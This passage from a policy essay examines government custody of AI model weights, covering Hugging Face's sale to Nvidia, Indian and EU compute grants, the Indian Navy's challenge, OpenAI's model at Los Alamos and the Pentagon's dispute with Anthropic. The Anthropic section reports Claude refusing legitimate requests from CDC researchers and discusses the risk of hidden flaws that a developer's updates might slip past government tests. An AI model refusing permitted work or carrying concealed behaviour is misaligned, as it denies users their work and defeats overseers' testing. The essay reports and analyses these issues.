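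If a government tried to save money by running a chatbot on the supercomputer that trained the model, the operator would have to set machines aside for it and take them away from researchers. Supercomputers such as Snellius mostly run jobs that wait in a queue and stop at a time limit, but a chatbot has to answer within seconds at any hour.

### Dependence on Hugging Face

Most developers of open models, including public developers, distribute them through Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts models and datasets. It hosts Apertus's weights and the part of GPT-NL's training data that TNO can publish. Hugging Face has over three million models and 18 million users, according to Huang's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026). In September 2026 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI processors, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The companies expect to complete the deal in the first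 half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026).

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promises that the site will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will need Nvidia's processors to use it. Nvidia could keep this promise and still favour its own products. *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (Indian Express, 2026) mentions the worry that models on the site might eventually run fastest on Nvidia's hardware, and predicts that competition authorities in the United States and Europe will examine the deal. *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026) notes that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before. Delangue has called the concentration of power the biggest risk in AI.

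For a European government, the purchase would mean that one company both supplies the hardware that public institutions train on and owns the site where they publish the results. American law already applied to Hugging Face because it was an American company, and GPT-NL's developers had already trained their model on Nvidia's processors.

Moving Apertus's weights off Hugging Face would be easy. The licence allows anyone to host a copy, and the Swiss supercomputing centre could offer downloads itself. If 10,000 people a month downloaded the 140 GB model, traffic would average a little over four gigabits per second, which a large research network can handle. Getting users to switch would be harder, because they look for models on Hugging Face and their software downloads them from there automatically.

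No public institution appears to have announced a move to a public repository because of the sale. An institution could easily have made a spare copy without announcing it, and there is little reason to hurry because the deal is still months from completion.

GPT-NL is less exposed, because TNO delivers the weights to its customers itself. Lensink says people often ask her whether GPT-NL will end up as an American company. She tells them it belongs to public organisations and that TNO will never become American.

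## Compute grants in India and the European Union: what developers had to give

GPT-NL and Apertus belong to the public institutions that trained them, so those institutions could choose who received the weights. A government that gives compute to a private company has to settle who will receive the weights before training starts, while the company still needs the machines. India and the European Union have both published terms for such grants. Most of these terms cover who may use the finished model, and only the Indian Navy asks to own it.

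| Scheme | What a winner receives | What it gives in return | Does the state get the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI Grand Challenge (EU, 2024) | €250,000 and 2 million processor-hours | Release for non-commercial use, or published findings | Only if the winner chooses release |
| IndiaAI call for foundation models (2025) | Grants or computing credits, possibly equity investment later | A permanent licence for public use | The call doesn't require it |
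| Frontier AI Grand Challenge (EU, 2026) | Up to 2.5 per cent of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for a year | Open release | Yes, along with everyone else |
| Indian Navy challenge | Help in obtaining state compute | Ownership of the weights, code and training data | Yes |

### What India asked for

In January 2025 India's government invited companies and researchers to use Indian data to build foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others can adapt. The call was part of the IndiaAI Mission, a programme with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.2 billion). Private companies own the processors, and *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), a press release from the IT ministry (MeitY), lists ten suppliers that offered more than 18,000 in total. The mission would pay up to 40 per cent of an eligible user's computing bill.

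The suppliers' prices would not have kept developers from moving a finished model elsewhere. Cloud companies often charge customers for moving data out, but the lowest bidder quoted zero. Even at the market price in the ministry's table, which was ₹14.82, presumably per gigabyte, moving a 210 GB model would have cost about $36.

Under the call's terms, which the newspaper Janmabhumi reprinted in English, the developer keeps the intellectual property in the model and the government receives a "perpetual license" for public use. domain-b's *India gets into AI mode, plans to build own LLM* (2025) reported the same terms the day after the launch. Abhishek Singh, who runs the mission, described the government's rights more strongly, saying developers would make money from the models but the government would "retain full autonomy" to use them for the public good, according to Outlook Business'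 *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission*.

The reprinted terms don't support quite that much autonomy. They gave the government permission to use a model but no means of obtaining it. They did not require developers to deliver the weights, run the model in India, or list it on AIKosh, the government's portal for datasets and models. Individual winners may have accepted such duties later, since applicants had to propose their own deliverables and winners were to receive formal funding agreements.

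The terms evidently didn't put applicants off, since IndiaAI counted 506 proposals over three phases. Only 43 were for large language models, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs*. The first four winners were Sarvam, Soket, Gnani and Gan AI. *From Proposals to Products*, an assessment by the Indian think tank IMPRI, notes that the programme also helps pay for data and staff. The number of applicants is weak evidence of whether firms would accept government custody of their weights, because India asked for little in return for substantial support.

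### A licence without a copy

A licence gives a ministry the legal right to use a model, but the ministry also needs the file containing its weights to run it independently. Suppose a ministry builds an advice service for farmers that sends each question to the developer's servers. If the developer doubles its prices, the licence doesn't oblige it to supply processors and electricity for free. If the developer goes bankrupt and switches off its servers, the ministry loses access to the model even though its licence is permanent.

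The ministry could ask a court to order delivery, arguing that a right to use the model is meaningless without a copy, and it might well win. But the farmers would have no service in the meantime, and a bankrupt company may have nobody left who knows which files make up the model. A licence alone doesn't let a government stop the model, run it without its developer or inspect it.

The wording is also unclear on smaller points. "Public use" could mean use by public bodies or use for the public's benefit, and a private contractor that runs a chatbot for a state hospital might qualify under only one reading. The reprinted terms don't settle whether the government may retrain the model or whether its licence covers later versions, which could matter a lot because a language model can look dated within a year.

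India could have used the mission's milestone payments to close the main gap. The mission could withhold a winner's last payment until its own staff had loaded the weights onto a government machine and checked that the model worked. The developer might object that every extra copy is another one to steal. Otherwise it would give up little by accepting this condition, if the licence is as broad as Singh suggested, and the condition would apply while the developer was still waiting for money from the state.

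### The argument over Sarvam's subsidy

Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up, won the mission's largest single subsidy, ₹98.68 crore (about $11 million). According to Outlook Business, this went towards six months' use of 4,096 Nvidia H100s, processors commonly used to train AI models.

The sum closely matches the ministry's price list. At the lowest six-month rate for one version of the H100, ₹139 an hour, 4,096 processors would cost about ₹246 crore for 180 days, and 40 per cent of that is ₹98 crore. Sarvam would have had to cover the other ₹148 crore or so from elsewhere or through a further deal with the government. The negotiated price may have saved the company more than the subsidy did. At the market rate in the ministry's table, the same hours would have cost about ₹709 crore, though big customers rarely pay list prices.

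In 2025 Paras Chopra, founder of the software company Wingify, questioned why privately funded start-ups could publish their models while Sarvam's, which taxpayers subsidised, remained closed. Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar answered that the mission's support was a "compute-for-equity" arrangement. He also pointed to the company's pledge to build public-interest applications and lower the cost of inference in India.

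Kumar's answer is reasonable if the government received shares, because the public would already have something for its money and publishing the model could make the shares worth less. But under the call, the first support is a grant or computing credits, and the government may later take equity in return for further funding if both sides agree. The ministry was reportedly considering a stake of 2 to 4 per cent in firms that received processors, so the terms may have changed after the call, or Kumar may have been describing a deal that was still being negotiated. Either way, a small shareholding wouldn't give the government a copy of the weights.

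Chopra's argument isn't conclusive either. Governments subsidise factories without expecting free goods from them. A model is different mainly because copying it for the public costs almost nothing. The developer's cost is lost sales, which depend on whether customers pay for the model itself or for someone to run it.

Sarvam settled the matter when its other co-founder, Vivek Raghavan, told The Economic Times that the company would release the models under permissive licences. Singh confirmed that the government-sponsored language models would be publicly available. The government may have planned this for some time, since *IndiaAI Mission selects three new start-ups for building India's own foundation model* describes the 120-billion-parameter model that Sarvam won support to build in April 2025 as "open source". But the call did not require models to be open source, so a winner who didn't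 want to publish could cite its text.

### What Sarvam released

In March 2026, Sarvam published two models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* explains that the company trained both from scratch, entirely in India, on the mission's processors. The government's special licence hardly matters for these two models, because the Apache licence gives everyone at least the same rights.

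The company offers both sets of weights through AIKosh, the government's portal, and Hugging Face. However, AIKosh appears to store only the smaller model and send anyone who wants the larger one to another site, probably Hugging Face. In late May 2026, the portal's page for the larger model, AIKosh's *sarvam-105b* (2026), showed a file size of zero and 410 "redirects". The same page gave the smaller model's size as 59.92 GB, about right for 30 billion parameters at two bytes each. Four older Sarvam models on the portal also had a file size of zero.

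If so, a government portal for Indian AI relies on Hugging Face, an American company that Nvidia has agreed to buy, to store the larger of the two models. BharatGen, which unveiled a 17-billion-parameter model in February 2026, also publishes through Hugging Face, according to ETV Bharat's *Sarvam AI And BharatGen Unveil Their Latest AI Models*. The government could easily end its own reliance by downloading the larger model's 210 GB file, and some ministry may well have a copy already.

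A ministry that held the weights would still need software and hardware to run them. Open Source For You's *Sarvam AI Launches Open Source Models But Developer Adoption Faces Friction* (2026) reports that early users found gaps in the tools for running the models. The larger model uses only about 10 billion of its parameters for each token, which reduces the computation, but the machine has to keep all 105 billion in memory. Even compressed to one byte per parameter, the model needs at least two 80 GB processors.

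Sarvam's engineers also rewrote much of the software that runs the smaller model. They report that it produces three to six times as many tokens per H100 as a comparable Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba, while answering each user at the same speed. Sarvam's post refers outside users to sample code for three standard software packages. If the company has kept its fastest software to itself, a ministry that ran the published weights would pay more per answer than Sarvam does.

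If Sarvam had kept the weights private, India's loss would have depended on the task. In Sarvam's own tests, the larger model does about as well as other open models of its size. It beats GLM-4.5-Air and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B at some tasks but loses to both on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. A ministry that wanted help with code could have used either of them instead. Sarvam reports a much bigger advantage in Indian languages, where its model won about 90 per cent of comparisons with its rivals. But Sarvam designed that test and used Google's Gemini 3 to judge it, so speakers of those languages should probably check the result before a government relies on it.

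Sarvam has published the weights but still charges developers for access to the models on its servers, and it uses the larger model in its own assistant, Indus. Competitors can now offer the same models, so Sarvam has to compete on price, service and whatever it trains next. A company that earns most of its money from access to closed models would give up far more by publishing its weights. Sarvam says it is ready to train much larger models, and the March release doesn't oblige it to publish them.

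### The EU's first competition

The European Union's first competition for AI developers included a release requirement, but also gave them a way to avoid it. The Large AI Grand Challenge opened in November 2023 under AI-BOOST, an EU-funded project that runs AI competitions. EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and participating countries buy and share supercomputers, provided the computing time. According to AI4Europe's *AI-BOOST > Large AI Grand Challenge*, applicants had to be small or medium-sized companies established in the EU, and their projects had to be purely civilian. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the project's report on its first year, lists 280 registrations and 94 complete applications.

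Four companies won the Large AI Grand Challenge in 2024: Lingua Custodia of France, which makes language software for finance; Textgain of Belgium, which analyses hate speech; and two translation companies, Unbabel of Portugal and Tilde of Latvia. They shared €1 million and eight million processor-hours on LUMI and Leonardo, supercomputers in Finland and Italy. At €2 an hour, a rough guess for processors of that age, each winner's computing time was worth €4 million, sixteen times its cash prize. The European Cluster Collaboration Platform's *AI-BOOST Large AI Grand Challenge* describes the money as "equity-free", so the EU didn't take shares in return. EuroHPC later gave the fifth-ranked applicant, Multiverse Computing, 800,000 hours on the Spanish machine MareNostrum 5.

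Each company had a year to train a model with at least 30 billion parameters. The winners would then have to release their models "under an open-source licence for non-commercial use" or publish their research findings, according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*.

The wording of the release option is odd, because open-source licences, such as Apache's, normally allow commercial use. A ban on commercial use makes sense for winners such as Unbabel and Tilde, which sell translation, because competitors could otherwise have offered their models to customers as soon as they were released. However, the ban makes the models less useful to the public. A university could study one freely, but a company building a service on it for a town council might need a separate licence.

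A winner could also publish its findings and keep the weights private. It may have good reason to do so. Textgain, for example, might hesitate to publish a model trained on a large collection of hate speech. But the published terms don't require winners to give a reason. If a winner publishes only a paper, public bodies get no right to use the model, which is less than India's call gave its government.

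The timing also favours the winners, because the duty falls due after they have used the computing time, when the EU has little left to withhold. LUMI's announcement is worded more softly than the one from CORDIS, describing release or publication as "expected" of the winners.

Both announcements came out before the companies had trained their models, so they show only what the five promised. A company that never published its weights could still have kept its promise by publishing its findings, so anyone checking later would have to look for a paper as well as a model. Neither announcement sets a standard for the findings, so a short conference paper might satisfy the duty just as well as a detailed account of the training data and methods, which would help other developers a great deal.

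### The frontier competition

The EU dropped this choice from its second competition, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which it launched in February 2026 to support a single model with at least 400 billion parameters. EuroHPC JU (2026) put the prize at up to 2.5 per cent of its total computing capacity for one year. *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026), published by CINECA, the Italian centre that operates Leonardo, lists open weights and an open architecture among the requirements. The EU also seems to have dropped the ban on commercial use. In its call, *Turning strategy into action* (2026), the European Commission expects the competition to make open models widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses.

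The EU was also stricter about applicants. A company had to lead each bid, and the companies involved had to be established in the EU and under EU control. The published criteria for the first competition mentioned only where a company was established, so a small European firm with foreign owners could probably have entered. Applicants also needed experience with models of more than 100 billion parameters, which few European companies have.

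Publishing the weights means that nobody can take the finished model away from European users, but it doesn't keep the developers, their training data or their next model in Europe. The EU control rule is meant to help with that. The announcements don't cover what happens if a foreign company buys the winner after the award. As in Baker's example of MySQL, the public would keep what the developer had already published, but the new owner could keep later models closed.

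In June 2026 the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. According to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner of the Frontier AI Grand* (2026), the consortium's model will cover all 24 official EU languages and be openly available. heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model* reports that Domyn already has models with up to 355 billion parameters and works with Nvidia, which offers some of them packaged with the software needed to run them. The rule on EU control therefore doesn't free the project from American suppliers.

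The model has been promised but not yet released. If the year of computing time started soon after the award, it will end around the middle of 2027. At two bytes per parameter, a 400-billion-parameter model takes up 800 GB and needs at least ten 80 GB processors to hold it. Most public bodies will therefore need someone to run it for them, but the prize the EU announced pays for training.

Companies can also use EuroHPC's machines without entering a competition, with far fewer obligations. Time on the machines is free under the ordinary calls. EuroHPC JU says that users of its AI facilities generally agree to acknowledge the machines in their publications, take part in events that publicise the results and write a final report. Individual calls can add conditions, but the general terms do not require users to publish a model or deposit a copy. A start-up that trains a model this way can normally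 keep the weights and sell access to them.

For the big prizes, a duty to release the model appeals to officials because anyone can check compliance by trying to download it, and nothing is left to enforce once the developer has complied. Kumar's pledge of cheaper inference in India is much harder to enforce, because officials would have to monitor the company's prices for years and decide what counts as cheap. But a release gives officials no continuing influence over the developer.

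### The model that the Indian Navy wants to own

The Indian Navy wants terms closer to government custody. *Design and Development of Sovereign Multi-Modal Foundation Model* is a challenge from iDEX, the defence ministry's scheme for working with start-ups. It calls for a model that can handle text, images, audio and sensor readings, in versions ranging from an office assistant to small models for autonomous vehicles and swarms. All source code, training data, training software and model weights would be the "exclusive intellectual property of the Indian Navy".

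The Navy would help the winner get authorisation to use computing power from the IndiaAI Mission, the same programme that lets Sarvam keep its intellectual property. So the source of the compute doesn't determine who ends up with the model. The mission is subsidising an industry so that its companies have something to sell, whereas the Navy is ordering a product for itself.

The Navy has also considered what it would need to run the models without the developer. Its staff would learn to update, retrain and redeploy them. The developer would have to provide "reproducible builds", meaning that someone else can follow the same steps from the source code and get the same software. The system has to work "air-gapped", with no connection to outside networks. With all this, a navy could keep using and updating the models if the company went bankrupt, unlike a ministry that had only a licence.

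This invitation is evidence of what the Navy wants, not of what a company has agreed to. A winner would gain experience and perhaps a reputation, but couldn't sell the model to anyone else. If the winner built on a model that someone else had published, the Navy could own the changes but couldn't stop others from using the original.

Exclusive ownership would not by itself give the Navy exclusive custody, because the challenge doesn't explicitly require the developer to delete its own copies. If the mission supplies processors in the usual way, the developer would also train the model on a private cloud company's machines, long before the Navy moved it to an isolated network. To be confident it had the only copy, the Navy would need to supply the training machines itself or control what left them, as NHS England did with Foresight.

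## OpenAI's model at Los Alamos and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Indian Navy wants to own a model so that it can run the model without the developer. The US government already runs private companies' models on classified networks without owning them. OpenAI and Anthropic trained these models without a government compute grant that could have carried conditions, and they have not published the weights. The government's dealings with the two companies are still useful evidence of what changes when a closed model's weights are stored on a government system.

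### A copy of o3 at a nuclear weapons laboratory

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), the model would be o1 or another in the same series, and OpenAI would work with Microsoft on the project. In August Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that Venado was running a later model, o3.

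Los Alamos shares the Venado supercomputer with Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the other two laboratories that look after America's nuclear weapons. Their researchers use it to study how plutonium ages and how to guard against biological threats, among other things. Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, so the laboratories had plenty of hardware to run the model.

In May 2025, an OpenAI representative brought the model's weights to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, with armed guards to protect the weights from theft. Keating (2026) reported this for the news site Vox in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, and van der Weij quotes the passage in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

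Venado later moved to a classified network. Keating dates the move to August, while the laboratory says only that it happened earlier in 2025. Los Alamos National Laboratory had planned the move from the start, according to its January 2025 announcement. Classified networks are separate from the public internet, so OpenAI presumably can't reach the model from its own offices.

The licence is not public. In their announcements, OpenAI and the laboratory don't mention how long it lasts, or whether OpenAI has to supply newer models or can demand that the laboratory delete its copy. The January agreement let OpenAI deliver o3 instead of o1. OpenAI has since written of "advanced reasoning models" on Venado, so it may have supplied more than one, but that wouldn't mean it has to keep supplying them.

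It is also unclear who may examine the files. The laboratory operates the machine, so unless OpenAI encrypted the weights, its staff could probably copy them or study the model's internal workings, though the licence may forbid both.

OpenAI arranged to have some say over how the laboratories use the model. For work on nuclear security, it promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. However, its researchers can review only the uses that the laboratories tell them about.

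### Why OpenAI could accept this

OpenAI kept its own copy of o3 and went on selling access to it. The laboratories were unlikely to take OpenAI's customers, since they wanted the model for their own research and weren't offering it to the public. The installation also let OpenAI serve scientists it could not otherwise have reached, because they can't enter classified nuclear information into a public chatbot.

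OpenAI had other reasons to agree. Scientists at the national laboratories test its models on difficult problems and give it feedback. Los Alamos had already helped the company evaluate whether its models could assist someone in making a biological weapon. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) described the agreement as part of OpenAI's effort to work with the Trump administration. OpenAI's main risk was theft of the weights, and a nuclear weapons laboratory is probably among the safer places to put them.

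Exclusive government custody would have required OpenAI to stop running o3 on its own servers and send all its customers to a government machine. The Los Alamos agreement is good evidence that a developer will give a government a copy of valuable model weights when its business can carry on as before, but very little evidence that a developer would hand over its only copy.

The laboratories got something close to what a GPT-NL customer gets. They can keep running o3 if OpenAI's own service goes down, but they can't stop OpenAI from offering it to anyone else. Grider, one of the people Keating interviewed, said he was surprised by how quickly people at the laboratories had come to depend on the model.

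### The two uses Anthropic refused to allow

OpenAI and Los Alamos have had no public dispute over how the laboratories use o3. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over their arrangement led to lawsuits that put many of the arrangement's details on the public record. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, contains a long account of undisputed facts.

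American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In March 2025 the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, began using Claude Gov, a set of versions for national-security work. It got them through Anthropic's partners, identified in Open's *The Claude War* as the software company Palantir and Amazon Web Services. The weights of Claude Gov may therefore sit on machines that a contractor runs for the government, which is a weaker form of possession than a laboratory has when it keeps weights on its own supercomputer.

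Anthropic's usage policy for the Department was more permissive than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means using weapons that choose and attack people without human control.

These limits caused no trouble at first. The Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Department platform, and the Department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

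Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged drafts by email from December to early March. On 9 January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from the Department and its contractors. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

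The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Both allowed up to six months for the Department to phase Claude out. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and later that week the Department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. (This dispute is separate from the June 2026 order that briefly suspended access to Anthropic's most capable models.)

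### Whether Anthropic could switch Claude off

Hegseth's designation relied on a four-page memo that Michael had written the day before. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company thought the military had crossed one of its limits. He wrote that the Department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

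Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector denied this in declarations to the California court, made under penalty of perjury. They said that Anthropic only supplies the model, and that once the Department or its contractor has installed it, Anthropic can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The model also doesn't change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Department and its cloud providers test before replacing the old one.

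According to the court's order, Anthropic has far less technical control over Claude Gov than over the commercial version:

| What Anthropic can do | Commercial Claude on Anthropic's servers | Claude Gov on the Department's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | Yes, automatically | No: a monitor records risk scores, but Anthropic can't see them |
| Block a harmful request | In some cases | No |
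| Change the model | Yes | Only by supplying a new one for the Department to test |
| Shut the model down | Yes | No |
| Enforce its usage policy | Through the contract and technical safeguards | Through the contract only |

In April, Anthropic repeated to the appeals court in Washington that it had no visibility into the deployed model, no way to control it and no "kill switch", as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported.

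In one of his two declarations in the California case, Michael described an unnamed Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. In the other, he recalled a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call them in real time for permission to go beyond one of the limits. These incidents bear on whether Anthropic might want to interfere, but they don't show how it could interfere with a model that the Department had already installed. Michael mentioned no attempt to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the Department that Anthropic had no objection to it.

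The government's lawyers eventually stopped defending the claim. They argued instead that Anthropic could alter a model "preemptively and surreptitiously" before delivering it. A new version might contain a hidden flaw that the Department's tests would miss.

This argument is harder to dismiss, because nobody can rule out every hidden behaviour in a large model by asking it questions. Having the weights allows closer inspection, although researchers still understand only part of what goes on inside. But the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other model of its kind, so Los Alamos has the same problem with o3. The Department's remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was that it didn't trust the company.

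### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued twice. In California, it challenged the announcements of 27 February and the designation under a 2010 law on military purchasing. Judge Rita Lin suspended these measures in March and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The 2010 law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and she also found no basis for treating Anthropic as one.

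Lin gave some weight to the government's continued negotiations with Anthropic. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. If the government had really believed that Anthropic might sabotage its weapons, it would not have been trying to sign a new contract with the company.

The second designation relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under that law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

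The appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court's finding that the Department had "ample support" for seeing a national-security risk in Claude. The majority held that the 2018 law doesn't require bad intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The risk that Claude might fail to cooperate during an operation, when lives might depend on it, was enough. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required bad intent.

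As evidence that the worry was reasonable, the court cited an incident in which Claude had refused to answer researchers at a federal agency. This seems to be a 2025 episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Lin had discounted it because the CDC was using the commercial model and Anthropic had helped fix the problem.

The two courts also treated updates differently. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained Claude and could in theory push updates to it. In the California case, undisputed evidence showed that the Department tests each new model before installing it. Anthropic therefore can't force an update on the Department. But the Department can't get a better version of Claude without trusting Anthropic again, and the appeals court was entitled to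 count that as a risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

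The court does not appear to have ruled by December 2026, so the designation under the 2018 law remains in force even though Anthropic won in California.

### Who should decide how the military uses a model

The Department argues that military decisions belong to elected leaders and the officers who answer to them, within the limits of the law. A commander can't plan to use a tool if the supplier may later decide that the mission breaks its terms. Calling the company for permission might take longer than the commander has. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over the Department.

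Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a further argument, which Michael made on the business channel CNBC on 20 November. He said the Department's suppliers include weapons developers, so a model that they can't use to develop weapons is a risk to its supply chain. This would explain why a dispute about the Department's own use led it to restrict its contractors too. But the prohibitions Michael described, on weapons development and battlefield management, are much broader than the two limits on record in the California case.

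In his statement of 26 February, Amodei accepted that the Department, "not private companies", makes military decisions, and Anthropic doesn't claim a right to approve operations. He objects to autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. Anthropic has tested Claude and knows how it fails, and it doesn't think the model is good enough to choose whom to kill. Similarly, a manufacturer that thought its engine unsafe at high altitude would be reluctant to sell it for high-altitude flight, even to a customer with a legal right to fly there.

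Amodei argued that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, "all lawful uses" is a weak limit, because an agency could legally gather far more information about Americans than legislators intended.

I would expect the reliability argument to weaken as models improve, and the Department can run its own tests.

The surveillance argument will still apply as models improve, but a new law would settle it better than one company's contract, which has no effect on agencies that buy from other companies.

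The two sides agree that the Department may choose its contractors. Anthropic calls that choice the Department's "prerogative", and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Lin likewise wrote that the Department is free to choose its AI vendor. The two sides dispute whether the government may also punish a supplier that refuses its terms. Seventeen former national-security officials told the appeals court in October that such punishment would discourage developers from setting any safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

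### What the Pentagon still needed from Anthropic

The Department spent months negotiating to remove the two limits, though it could have ignored them if Anthropic could neither see nor stop what the Department did with Claude. Part of the reason is probably legal. Claude reached the Department through contractors who had agreed to Anthropic's terms and had their own business with Anthropic to protect. The Department also wanted Claude on a new platform, which required a new agreement.

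Anthropic's training also stays in the weights after delivery. A model that has learned to refuse certain requests will keep refusing them on a classified network, where the developer can't intervene. The CDC needed Anthropic's help when the commercial model refused its researchers' prompts. A government with the weights could try to train the refusals away itself, if the licence allowed it.

The Department had also built Claude into its work. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, reported before the designation that removing Claude would probably take at least three months. Staff would have to change how they fed data into their models and how they shared it with intelligence agencies, which also used Claude widely. After the talks collapsed, the military kept using Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war, according to a CNBC report that Freedom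 Bunker cites.

Anthropic couldn't exploit this dependence by threatening to switch Claude off, because the installed copy would have kept working through any dispute. This is the main benefit to a government of having the weights on its own systems. The case isn't a full test of that benefit because Anthropic never tried to withdraw Claude. It had offered to help with the transition, and Hegseth's order required it to keep providing services for up to six months.

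An installed copy of one model does not give a government access to the next one. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, which is unusually good at finding and fixing security flaws in software. White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it, and according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. Michael himself told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment". The government already held copies of Claude, but to get the new model it had to ask a company that it was describing in court as a threat.

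How much this matters depends on how quickly models improve. A bridge design is still useful after ten years, but a government with a two-year-old model might have adversaries with much better ones. An old model also lacks information about events after its training unless someone supplies it. Replacing a model on a classified network requires another delivery, another round of tests and another agreement with the developer.

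The Indian Navy hopes to avoid this by asking for the training data and software as well as the weights. A government that only licenses a finished model, as the laboratories and the Department appear to have done, would struggle to produce a successor from the weights alone. It could retrain the model on new documents, but it couldn't repeat the original training. It would also have to pay for its own research to keep up with the developer's.

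The Department had other suppliers to turn to. It had given OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's, according to Open. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. One of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

The Department's threat came from its power as a customer, and the existence of rivals also made the threat more credible. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026, but it still refused. The copies of Claude on the Department's systems gave Hegseth no extra leverage, because deleting them would have cost Anthropic only the business he was already threatening to end.

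A government that funds a model for a small language would have fewer alternatives than the Pentagon. If the developer of the only good model in that language went bankrupt or lost interest, no rival would have a replacement ready.

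## Software escrow, and what depositing weights would require

Businesses that depend on one supplier's software run a similar risk, and they commonly use escrow to deal with it. A customer normally gets a program it can run but not the source code, the text that programmers write and edit. If the supplier disappears, nobody else can properly fix or update the program. Under an escrow agreement, the supplier deposits the source code in advance so that the customer can get it if this happens. A government could ask for a model on similar terms, though a usable deposit has to contain more than the weights.

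### How the contract works

*Bankruptcy and Insolvency Issues* (Contreras, 2022) reprints licensing lawyer Heather Meeker's account of software escrow. The developer, the customer and the escrow agent sign a three-way agreement. The developer usually must deposit new source code whenever it gives the customer a new version. The customer typically pays the agent, because a developer close to bankruptcy may stop paying and the agent may then refuse to release anything.

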